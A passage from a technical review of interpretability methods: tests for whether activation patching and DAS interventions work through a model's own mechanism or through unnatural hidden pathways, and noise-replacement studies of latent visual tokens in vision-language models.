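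The local-PCA residual allows for a curved distribution. The experimenter takes the natural activations nearest to h and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions that explain most of their variation, typically 95%. The residual is the part of h that those directions cannot reproduce:

‖(I − P)(h − x)‖,

where x is a nearby natural activation and P projects onto the local directions. In the earlier example of activations on a circle, the centre had a Mahalanobis distance of zero, but its residual equals the radius. The reference points must be close to h, because every point outside a circle lies on a line that touches the circle somewhere, and would have a residual of zero there.

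The earth mover's distance compares two sets of activations. It is the smallest average distance between paired activations, over all ways of pairing the two sets. If the natural values are 0 and 2 and the altered values are both 1, the values in each pair differ by 1, so the distance is 1 even though both sets have the same mean. This measure can show that an intervention tends to produce unnatural activations, but it doesn't identify which ones. It also needs a baseline, since two samples of natural activations differ by chance.

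Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance to check three common interventions in language models:

- They added the difference between two average activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions.
- They replaced 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder.
- They swapped learned subspaces between 1,000 pairs of activations in a 7-billion-parameter model.

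In all three cases, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable natural sample was. The autoencoder result is notable because a reconstruction is meant to match the original activation. Grant and colleagues also computed other distances, including nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances. They stress that these differences do not show that the methods or the conclusions drawn from them are wrong.

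### Why distance does not settle the matter

An activation can be far from every natural one and still do no harm, because later layers may not respond to the difference. Liu and Chen measured how often this causes false alarms in a small synthetic network with hidden pathways. They set each distance measure's threshold to flag 90% of the interventions that depended on those pathways. At those thresholds, the nearest-neighbour, Mahalanobis and local-PCA measures also flagged 93 to 100% of changes that had no effect on later layers.

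A hidden pathway can also respond to a small change. If a unit fires at 3.1 but natural inputs never take it above 3.0, an activation just outside the natural range can trigger it.

Considering the size of the effect as well as the distance does not solve the problem. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes software for analysing reward models, which score the responses of language models. The software flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance, then labels them harmless if they have a small effect on the score and pernicious if they have a large one. But a patch that works through the normal mechanism should have a large effect. If it also includes a large change that later layers ignore, the software will label it pernicious. The software may also fail to flag a patch that triggers a hidden pathway from just outside the natural range.

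Grant and colleagues propose testing the unnatural part of the activation separately. Their Algorithm 1 has four steps:

1. Find the natural activations nearest to the altered activation ĥ, among those of the class that the intervention is meant to produce.
2. Use local PCA to project ĥ onto the directions in which these neighbours vary. Call the result ĥ_proj.
3. Compute the unnatural part, v = ĥ − ĥ_proj.
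4. Add v to many natural activations and record the largest change in the output. If this stays below a chosen tolerance, classify v as harmless.

In Liu and Chen's synthetic network, this procedure falsely flagged only 4% of harmless changes. But it can wrongly classify v as harmless, because step 4 tests v in combination with other activations. Suppose a hidden unit fires when its input exceeds 3, and ĥ_proj supplies 2.5 and v supplies 1. The intervention triggers the unit, but if none of the test activations supplies more than 1, adding v to them never triggers it, and the algorithm will classify v as harmless. Grant and colleagues describe the algorithm as an approximation and warn that it can miss effects that appear only in some contexts.

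### The dispute over dormant directions

The question of whether a successful patch used the right mechanism has been most contentious for subspace patching, which copies only part of an activation. For a single direction v of length 1, patching from activation h′ into h gives

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v.

This sets the value along v to that of h′ and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds v by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed and adjusting v until patching produces the answer that the researcher's hypothesis predicts. The share of patches that produce this answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

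As mentioned earlier, such a search can find a direction that the model does not use. The smallest example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden values:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃.

The output doesn't depend on h₁, so h₁ is disconnected. It depends on h₂, but h₂ is always zero on real inputs, so h₂ is dormant. The network therefore uses only h₃ on real inputs. Suppose x = 1 and x′ = 5, and we patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for x′, even though the patch didn't change h₃. The difference in h₁ between the two inputs determined how much the patch changed h₂, and the change in h₂ changed the output.

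To look for this effect in a real network, the researchers split v into a part that the next weight matrix ignores and a part that it can read. They then patched along the readable part alone. If v represents something that the model uses, most of the effect should remain. They applied the test to GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with one of two names, using directions that DAS had found in layer 8:

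| Patched at the last position | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the layer's output | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect, while the direction in the layer's output kept nearly all of it. Patching the whole MLP activation also slightly strengthened the original answer, which is hard to explain if the MLP normally carries the information about the names.

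In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations usually vary partly in directions that the next weights ignore, so a direction can fail the test even if the model uses it. As proof, they apply the test to h₃ in the small network. The readable part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

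However, (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45, and the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With the correct length, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this calculation it has the opposite effect.

This does not make the test work in the small network, because the misleading direction also passes. The output depends on the hidden values only along the direction (0, 2, 1), so the part of every direction that affects the output is the same after rescaling. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls the distinction between the directions artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden values would exchange their roles. The test can distinguish between directions in GPT-2 small because the MLP's output has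 768 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard switching 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, given that GPT-2 solves over 90% of the examples. They also show that a tiny change in probability can produce a large percentage reduction in logit difference. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%. The opposing argument is that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component matters if intervening on it consistently halves the logit difference, even if that doesn't switch the answer.

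A second experiment, on factual recall, trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only return one particular answer and would probably fail on other facts.

Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the experiment. Wu and colleagues would regard a confirmed dormant route as an interesting discovery about the network's structure, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what the network can do. But an intervention that succeeds through a dormant route is not evidence of which information a VLM uses to name the colour of a banana, because the model does not use that route on real photographs. The experiments on GPT-2 do not show how often this problem occurs.

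### Planting hidden pathways on purpose

Nobody knows which interventions on an ordinary network succeed through the model's own mechanism, so there is no way to score a test for this. Liu and Chen solved the problem by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They carried out 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations.

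The main experiments used two tasks. In the agreement task, the model continues a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet" with "is" or "are". In the gender task, it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". Prompts come in matched pairs, and an intervention succeeds if it switches the model's answer to the one for the other prompt in the pair.

Each planted unit reads x̃, the normalised input to an MLP at the last position, in a layer after the intervention. It computes

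a = ReLU(u·x̃ − b),

where u is a fixed direction. The threshold b equals the largest value of u·x̃ on any benchmark prompt, plus a small margin. The unit therefore outputs zero on all of these prompts, and Liu and Chen checked that the model's answers to them stayed the same. If the largest natural value is 3 and the margin is 0.5, an intervention that raises u·x̃ to 4.5 gives a = 1. In most configurations, exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation changed the logit difference by about 3.

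Each configuration contained 24 such units. Half read directions in which natural activations vary widely, so that an intervention could trigger them by going too far in an ordinary direction. The others read directions in which natural activations hardly vary. Liu and Chen built four families of pathways, which differ in where the signal goes next:

| Family | Destination of the planted signal |
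|---|---|
| Silent | New units that write directly to the model's output scores |
| Hijack | One existing neuron with a large effect on the answer |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each held within its natural range |

In the silent, hijack and distributed families, individual units can take values they never take on natural prompts. Liu and Chen call these pathways unit-visible. In the in-range family, every neuron has an ordinary value and only the combination is unnatural.

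The ground truth comes from running each intervention twice, with the planted pathways on and off. Suppose a positive logit difference means the model gives the expected answer. If the logit difference is 2 with the pathways on and −1 with them off, the intervention succeeded only because of the pathways. Liu and Chen call this a wrong-mechanism success. If the difference is 2 with the pathways on and 0.8 with them off, the pathways supplied more than half of the margin, but the intervention would have succeeded without them. Liu and Chen call this case pathway-dominated, and don't count it as a wrong-mechanism success.

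The interventions, none of which used Gaussian noise, included copying a whole activation, adding the difference between class averages at up to five times its normal strength, and patching along directions found by DAS.

### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), measures how much of the answer disappears when neurons in the layers after the intervention must stay within their natural ranges.

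1. Run the model on many natural prompts and group the runs by answer. For each answer and each MLP neuron at the last position, record the range between the 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles.
2. Run the intervention and record the answer and the logit difference, LD.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clip every neuron in the later layers to its range for that answer. Clip one layer at a time, so that each layer receives the clipped values from the layers before it. Record the new logit difference, LD_clipped.
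4. Compute

HPC = max(0, sign(LD) × (LD − LD_clipped)) / m,

where m is the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts.

Suppose m is 4. Copying activations from the run on the green banana into the run on the yellow one changes the logit difference to 2, so the model answers "green". If clipping the later neurons to their ranges in natural "green" runs changes the logit difference to −1, HPC is (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75, and the answer depended on out-of-range activity. If clipping gives 1.9 instead, HPC is only 0.025. The calculation requires the model and natural runs, but no labels showing which interventions used a hidden pathway.

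The procedure above is the loose variant. A strict variant clips only neurons that are active in fewer than 1% of natural runs with the same answer, so it often misses pathways that drive ordinary neurons too far. Another variant is meant to catch unnatural combinations by projecting each layer's activation, before clipping, onto the directions in which the 30 nearest natural activations vary.

### How well the tests work

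Liu and Chen scored each test by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine success. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the test tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones. The table shows the range of average AUROC across the four models.

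| Test | Gender, unit-visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, unit-visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA residual | 0.21–0.43 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.32–0.73 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Algorithm 1 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 |
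| HPC, loose | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| HPC with local projection | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

On the gender task, nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored below chance for every model and family, because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway were closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways allowed small changes to switch the answer, while the normal mechanism often required larger ones. This probably depends on how they built the pathways, which had thresholds just above the natural maximum and strong effects on the output. The result shows that a small distance does not guarantee a genuine mechanism, but it does not establish that wrong-mechanism successes are usually closer in ordinary networks.

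The loose variant of HPC scored 0.82 to 1.00 on unit-visible pathways. A high score is almost guaranteed for the silent family, because clipping a unit that is always zero on natural prompts switches it off, and the labels also come from switching it off. The hijack and distributed families are somewhat harder tests, but they also create the out-of-range activity that the method is designed to detect.

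These scores are also averages over separate configurations. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions from all configurations, the loose variant's score on unit-visible pathways in GPT-2's gender task fell from 0.83–0.87 to 0.68–0.77. Repeating one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware changed the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66 and the variant's score from 0.86 to 0.76.

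The in-range family is the most informative test because it violates the method's main assumption. In the three larger models, the loose variant scored 0.39 to 0.70 on it. Local projection raised the score to 0.73 to 0.85 in the two Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but the score on Qwen's gender task was still at chance (0.48). Liu and Chen regard these pathways as an open problem.

The benchmark is also relevant to the dispute over dormant directions. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with unit-visible pathways, 81 to 100% of its successes on the gender task were pathway-dominated. On the agreement task, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred DAS from using the main directions of natural variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model, it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways.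 Gradient descent will therefore often use a hidden pathway if one is available, so high interchange accuracy does not show that the direction belongs to the model's own mechanism.

### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are, so Liu and Chen also applied the loose variant to the original models. They measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1, meaning that out-of-range activity supplied more than a typical natural margin. This share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for full patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS.

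Restricted DAS gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the strongest direction of natural variation and the direction DAS had found. None of the 2,232 remaining successes had an HPC above 1, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that the genuine signal extends over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same restriction produced 154 successes on the agreement task, and 49 of them had an HPC above 1. Liu and Chen call these 49 candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway that they could switch off to confirm the mechanism.

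In a positive control using the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that used unit-visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The low rates in unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks rarely depend on individual neurons leaving their natural range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of neuron values.

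### Training interventions to stay natural

When a computer learns the intervention, as in DAS, researchers can penalise unnatural activations during training. Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss, which pulls the altered activation ĥ towards a target t. The target is the average of natural activations that have the properties the intervention is supposed to produce. For a patch that should represent "green" and "banana", t would be the average over photographs of green bananas. The loss is

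½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, t),

and they add it to the usual DAS loss with an adjustable weight. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights reduced the earth mover's distance from natural activations without lowering the interchange accuracy.

Another version applies only to the directions that DAS identifies as causal. Used alone on synthetic data with ten classes, this version reduced the earth mover's distance in the causal directions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes absent from training. Across 30 training runs, the distance accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on these classes. The runs used different losses, whose other effects may explain part of this relationship.

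Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and that reducing the distance does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The benchmark results reinforce this concern, since many interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were close to natural activations. The target is also an average, so it may itself be unnatural.

Liu and Chen instead penalise unnatural activity in the layers after the intervention. The penalty measures how far each later MLP activation lies from the main directions of variation in natural runs with the desired answer. They tested it only on GPT-2. On the gender task with unit-visible pathways, the penalty reduced the share of DAS successes that were pathway-dominated from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but it also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%.

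The penalty did not help much when DAS had no access to the normal mechanism. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, but 92 to 100% of its remaining successes on these pathways were still pathway-dominated. A researcher who searches the wrong part of the network can therefore find a direction that seems to work, even with the penalty. Neither loss applies directly to ordinary noise injection, which involves no training.

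### What a test on visual tokens would require

Liu and Chen studied only language models, so it is unknown how well their test would work on VLMs or on noise. But their formula could help with the corrupted banana run, where noise lowered the logit difference from 4 to −1 and the model answered "yellow". The experimenter would clip the later neurons to their ranges in natural "yellow" runs and repeat the noisy run. If the logit difference rose to 1, HPC would be (−1) × (−1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The answer "yellow" would then have depended on abnormal activity, which would support the explanation that noise disrupted the network. If the logit difference stayed at −1, individual neurons outside their natural ranges would be an unlikely cause, but an unnatural combination of neuron values could still be responsible.

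The test would need several changes to work for noise on visual tokens. Liu and Chen clip MLP neurons only at the last position, but this noise can disturb hundreds of image positions and the words of the question, so the experimenter would have to record natural ranges at all of these positions. Images of different sizes produce different numbers of tokens, so the ranges would have to come from images of one size or from groups of comparable tokens. Clipping MLP neurons also doesn't prevent attention from selecting the wrong tokens, so the test should cover the outputs of attention heads as well. In models with DeepStack, the ranges for the early layers must include the image features that enter there.

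The natural runs must also be varied enough. Liu and Chen used prompts built from templates, which vary much less than photographs. If the "yellow" runs contained only bananas on white tables, a banana in a tree could produce unusual but natural activity, and clipping would remove it. Even with well-chosen images, the ranges exclude 0.2% of natural values by definition, so in a model with 200,000 later neurons, about 400 would be out of range in an ordinary run. The experimenter should therefore apply the test to undamaged photographs that were not used to set the ranges, and check that HPC stays near zero. Later layers can also compensate for clipping, which would distort the estimate.

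Establishing ground truth would require planting pathways in the VLM that stay inactive on a large set of photographs. The experimenter could then test noise, blur, average activations and counterfactual images on the same questions, and count how often each one produces an answer that disappears when the planted pathways are turned off. This would compare the corruptions directly, but only for the kinds of pathway planted.

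## What noise tests show about latent visual tokens

Some VLMs generate new vectors, called latent visual tokens, while they reason. If a user asks about a small banana in a photograph of a crowded kitchen, such a model may write a few words, generate several latent visual tokens meant to represent an enlarged view of the banana, and then answer in words. To test whether the answer depends on these tokens, researchers have removed them or replaced them with noise, zeros, or tokens from unrelated images. The results vary so much between these methods that two researchers who each tried only one could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

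### How models generate and learn latent tokens

When a language model writes ordinary text, its next input is the vector of the word it has just chosen. In latent visual reasoning, a special marker in the text switches the model to a mode in which it uses its final activation as the next input, without choosing a word. After a set number of steps, often between 6 and 12, a closing marker returns the model to ordinary text. The words that follow can attend to these latent tokens, the image and the question.

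Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe how four such models learn to do this: LVR, LanteRn, ILVR and Monet. Their training examples include an intermediate image, usually a crop of the region that the question concerns. An encoder or a teacher model converts this image into K target vectors, called oracle latents. During supervised fine-tuning, the model minimises

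loss = text error + γ × average of ℓ(ẑₖ, zₖ*) over the K latent tokens,

where ẑₖ is a generated latent token, zₖ* is its oracle latent, ℓ is the squared error or cosine distance between them, and γ is a weight. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and no longer requires the latent tokens to match their targets.

The models obtain their targets in different ways. LVR encodes the whole picture and keeps the vectors for the relevant region, whereas LanteRn encodes a crop of that region separately. Monet's targets are activations of a teacher that sees the crop. ILVR uses a slowly updated copy of itself as the teacher and generates several blocks of latent tokens instead of one. During supervised fine-tuning, LVR and LanteRn also receive the oracle latents as input. In normal use, they continue from the latents they generate themselves, which may be much worse.

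### Matched noise in Monet and Mirage

In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Monet and Mirage, an earlier model trained for specific tasks. In Monet, they replaced every latent token on every question with the same vector. Accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench-4K and from 46.9% to 46.2% on MME-RealWorld-Lite. On V*, a 191-question test of fine details in photographs, it rose from 82.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one correct answer.

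They tried more replacements in Mirage, which had to plan a route around obstacles. Mirage has two training stages, and they tested it after each (accuracy in %):

| Latent tokens | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage's own | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| The same vector everywhere | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Own tokens plus Gaussian noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Gaussian noise alone | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| Values near zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

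Li and colleagues gave the noise the same mean and standard deviation as the original tokens. Contrary to what they state, this does not rule out a distribution shift, because matched noise can still combine values in ways that real activations never do, as the earlier example with two correlated coordinates showed.

The researchers do not say whether they matched the mean of the noise to real latent tokens separately for each dimension or used one mean and one standard deviation for all dimensions. This choice affects how far the noise departs from real tokens. Suppose all latent tokens have length 1, and tokens from different questions have an average cosine similarity of 0.9. The average token then accounts for about 90% of the squared length of each. If the mean was matched for each dimension, the noise would keep this shared part and have a similarity of about 0.9 to any real token.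 The test would remove what distinguishes one question from another but could not show whether the model needs the shared part. With a single mean and standard deviation, the noise would also remove most of the shared part and have a similarity near zero. In their table of results, the researchers describe the noise as having a mean of zero, which fits a single mean better.

The mistaken claim about the distribution does little to weaken the conclusion. An unnatural replacement is more likely to lower accuracy than to preserve it, so if Mirage still plans routes equally well with noise in place of the original tokens, it did not need them to reach that accuracy.

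The collapse to 35.5% cannot be due to missing information either, because pure noise removed at least as much of it and cost only 0.8 points. Li and colleagues report that values near zero made the model repeat itself. Normalisation may be part of the reason. The common variant that does not subtract the mean turns a vector with the same tiny value μ in every dimension into

(μ, μ, …, μ) / μ = (1, 1, …, 1).

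The first attention layer would then receive a vector of normal strength in a direction that real latent tokens probably never have, so the near-zero vector would disturb the model instead of acting as a blank.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model, CapImagine, to describe the intermediate image in words. When they altered its descriptions, accuracy on V* fell from 85.9% to 22.5%, and they conclude that words have a much stronger causal effect than latent tokens. However, they had a language model rewrite the descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, while the replacement latent tokens did not point to any answer. A fairer comparison would give an irrelevant description to CapImagine, or latent tokens that represent the wrong object to Monet.

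### Five replacements in four models

Viveiros and colleagues applied a wider set of replacements to LVR, LanteRn, ILVR and Monet. Four contain no information about the current image: oracle latents from an unrelated image, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, zeros, and skipping, which closes the latent block as soon as it opens. The fifth is the correct oracle latents, which should help a model that uses latent tokens but generates poor ones. The table shows accuracy (%) on VisCoT, a dataset that supplied most of the training data for LVR, LanteRn and Monet. SFT and RL mark results after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

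| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn, SFT | LanteRn, RL | Monet, SFT | Monet, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 83 | 76 | 83 |
| Correct oracle latents | 63 | 77 | 79 | 83 | 77 | 86 |
| From an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 78 | 82 | 75 | 81 |
| Gaussian noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 82 | 71 | 82 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 82 | 41 | 85 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 79 | 82 | 78 | 83 |

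Testing only one replacement for latent tokens can be misleading, as Monet shows after supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy is 76% with the latent tokens it generates, 78% without any, 71% when noise replaces them, and 41% when zeros replace them. Monet therefore did not need its latent tokens to reach 76%, and the zeros themselves must have caused errors. Without the other results, the drop to 41% would have looked like strong evidence that Monet reasons with its latent tokens.

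Viveiros and colleagues report that this version of Monet always gave an answer in the expected format, so the damage was not simply a failure to answer. In Monet after reinforcement learning, zeros received 7.1% of the attention from the reasoning words after the latent block, compared with 1.9% for Monet's own latent tokens. But zeros did not reduce that version's accuracy, so the extra attention alone cannot explain the collapse.

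### Why preserved accuracy tells us more than lost accuracy

A simple model makes the difference clear. Let I be the accuracy that a model loses because the content of its latent tokens is missing, and let D(r) be the accuracy it loses because replacement r disturbs the later computation. If the two losses add up, an uninformative replacement costs

drop(r) = I + D(r).

As in the engineering comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues, I is the same for every uninformative replacement, so any difference between the drops comes from D. If no replacement improves the computation by itself, D(r) is never negative, and therefore

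I ≤ the smallest drop among the replacements.

For Monet on VisCoT, the drops are 1, 5, 35 and −2 points. The smallest, −2, suggests that the picture-specific content contributed nothing measurable to accuracy, and that disturbance caused nearly all of the 35-point drop under zeros. A large drop under one replacement doesn't show that I is large, because D may account for all of it, but if any replacement preserves accuracy, I must be small.

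Skipping the tokens is not always the gentlest replacement. Viveiros and colleagues also tested Monet on GQA, a set of questions that require several reasoning steps (accuracy in %):

| Latent tokens | Monet, SFT | Monet, RL |
|---|---|---|
| Monet's own | 70.2 | 74.7 |
| From an unrelated image | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 41.7 | 75.0 |
| Zeros | 33.8 | 75.5 |
| Skipped | 33.1 | 75.1 |

After supervised fine-tuning, removing Monet's latent tokens now reduces accuracy on GQA as much as replacing them with zeros. The test with tokens from an unrelated image shows that the model needs something that latent tokens for different images have in common, but not the information about this particular image. A researcher who trusted removal alone because of the VisCoT results would miss this distinction and conclude only that Monet needs its latent tokens. After reinforcement learning, none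 of the replacements reduces accuracy, so the model no longer depends even on what the tokens have in common.

### How preserved accuracy can still mislead

The ceiling on I applies only to what the model needed, which may be less than what it used. If Monet reads a banana's colour from both the image and its latent tokens, replacing the latent tokens won't change the answer, as in the earlier cases of redundancy. To test for this redundancy, an experimenter could let the model generate its latent tokens from the intact photograph and then hide the banana's visual tokens before the model answers.

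Li and colleagues ran a similar test with 30 new questions about regions that Monet had already examined. Monet answered 76.67% correctly with the image, but did worse than text-only guessing with only the latent tokens. This makes it less likely that the tokens hold a usable second copy of the image. However, the sample is small, and a model that has never had to answer from latent tokens alone may fail even if they contain the information.

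Accuracy can also stay the same when answers change, because a replacement may correct as many answers as it spoils. Even when accuracy does change, the effect is easy to overlook if it goes in the unexpected direction. Skipping LVR's latent tokens raised its accuracy on VisCoT from 73% to 78%. With about 3,000 questions, at least 150 answers changed, so the tokens did affect the output, apparently for the worse. On GQA, skipping them raised accuracy from 78.1% to 83.7%. Viveiros and colleagues used a one-sided test for a benefit from the model's own tokens, so harmful effects do not count as reliance.

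Their test requires a model to do significantly better with its own tokens than with every uninformative replacement. None of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark passed. The test is a sensible standard for proving that a model benefits from its tokens, but it becomes harder to pass as researchers add replacements. Failing it does not prove that the tokens provide no benefit. Proving that would require an equivalence test with a stated margin, as described for the size-matched null.

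Selecting the best of several results also introduces a bias. Suppose a replacement changes whether the answer is correct on 10% of questions. On the 191 questions of V*, the measured change in accuracy then has a standard error of about

√(0.10 / 191) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

The highest of four independent results is, on average, about one standard error above the true value. So if all four replacements truly lowered the score by 2.4 points, the best one would show no loss on average. On VisCoT's 3,000 questions, picking the best of four could hide a loss of only about 0.6 points. The actual bias is probably smaller because the four results use the same questions and are not independent. Choosing the best replacement on half the questions and measuring its effect on the other half would remove the bias.

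Two practical details can also hide an effect. ILVR scored 83.9% on GQA under every condition, but it generated latent tokens for only 1.1% of the questions, so there was almost nothing to replace. After reinforcement learning, Monet sometimes stopped without answering when its latent tokens were disturbed. Viveiros and colleagues then added the beginning of a final sentence and let the model complete it. This is reasonable for testing whether the model can still find the answer, but it hides the tokens' role in getting the model to state one.

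### When swapping latent tokens changes little

Replacing latent tokens with those from another question avoids unnatural values, but the swap may hardly change anything. Viveiros and colleagues compared the tokens that each model generated for different VisCoT questions and found average cosine similarities from 0.82 in ILVR to 0.98 in LanteRn. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity c,

distance = √(2(1 − c)).

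Two unit-length vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 are 0.2 apart, compared with 1.41 for two unrelated vectors. If a swap moves a token by only a fifth of its length, preserved accuracy mostly shows that a small change had a small effect.

The generated tokens were also poor copies of their targets. When Viveiros and colleagues compared them with the oracle latents for 300 questions, the closest match was the correct one at most 3.3% of the time. Their replacement from an unrelated image used oracle latents, which in most models differ between images much more than the generated tokens do (average similarity 0.22 to 0.60). They call this replacement in-distribution, but it resembles what LVR and LanteRn received during training, not what these models generate. Monet's oracle latents have an average similarity of 0.96, so using an unrelated image changed only a small part of them. This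 fits the GQA result, where Monet kept its accuracy as long as the common part was preserved.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, made adversarial versions of ordinary photographs by changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, in a pattern optimised to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. They then swapped the latent tokens, giving the model one version of a photograph with the tokens it had generated for the other.

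The adversarial tokens did not change accuracy on ordinary V* images in any of the three models tested (LVR 72%, Monet 70%, SkiLa 73%). On the adversarial images, accuracy stayed between 0% and 5% even with the tokens from the ordinary images. Chen and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens have little influence on the answer.

The swap was a weak test of this. On another benchmark, MMVP, SkiLa's tokens for the ordinary and adversarial versions of an image had a similarity of 0.978, almost the same as the similarity between its tokens for different questions (0.980). The attack also targeted the model's preference at the end of the question, just before latent reasoning begins, so it could succeed without altering the tokens.

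Zeros had a larger effect, lowering Monet's accuracy by 8 points on both V* and MMVP. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' statement that zeros have a negligible impact, although the drop could again come from disturbance. On the adversarial images, zeros raised Monet's accuracy from 2% to 8% on V* and from 4.7% to 10% on MMVP. The attack's pattern may depend on the rest of the computation running undisturbed, in which case almost any interference would weaken it.

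### Models trained to need their latent tokens

Viveiros and colleagues also built positive controls for their test by retraining LanteRn on data where the tokens supply information that is otherwise missing or hard to obtain.

For one control, they hid the relevant region of each input image but computed the oracle latents from the unhidden crop. In the kitchen photograph, this would mean covering the banana and supplying its appearance only through the latent tokens. For the other, they created puzzles with shapes similar to Tetris pieces. The model sees a shape before and after a rotation and has to choose which of four options shows a third shape after the same rotation. The oracle latents come from a picture that demonstrates the rotation. They also trained comparison models with meaningless placeholders instead of latent tokens. Accuracy is in %:

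| Latent tokens | Ordinary images | Masked images | Rotation puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct oracle latents | 79 | 75 | 86 |
| The model's own | not reported | not reported | 33 |
| From an unrelated image | 78 | 61 | 30 |
| Gaussian noise | 79 | 59 | 26 |
| Zeros | 80 | 59 | 25 |
| Comparison model with placeholders | 79 | 59 | 34 |

On ordinary images, the placeholders work as well as the oracle latents. This suggests that the published models learned to do without their tokens because the full image already gives them everything in a crop. On masked images, noise lowers accuracy from 75% to 59%, so the test can detect reliance on the latents.

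Noise and zeros both reduce accuracy to 59%, the same accuracy as the comparison model that never received the hidden information. If the noise had also disrupted the network, accuracy should have fallen further. In Monet on VisCoT, by contrast, zeros reduced accuracy to 41%, far below the 78% that the same model achieved without latent tokens. Comparing against a model that lacks the information but works normally helps to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of disrupting the network.

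The positive controls do not show that the models can generate useful latent tokens. On the puzzles, LanteRn scored 33% with its own tokens, about the same as the placeholder model, and 30% with unrelated tokens. With 400 test puzzles, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so the difference between LanteRn's two scores could be due to chance.

The puzzle may also make the oracle latents unusually helpful. In an example from Viveiros and colleagues, the question states the rotation in words, and the label of the intermediate image suggests that the image shows the third shape already rotated. The model would then only have to match this shape to one of the options. Real intermediate steps will usually reveal less, and the controls don't show how well the test would detect a weaker reliance, such as two or three points.

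### Tokens that must be present but can have the wrong content

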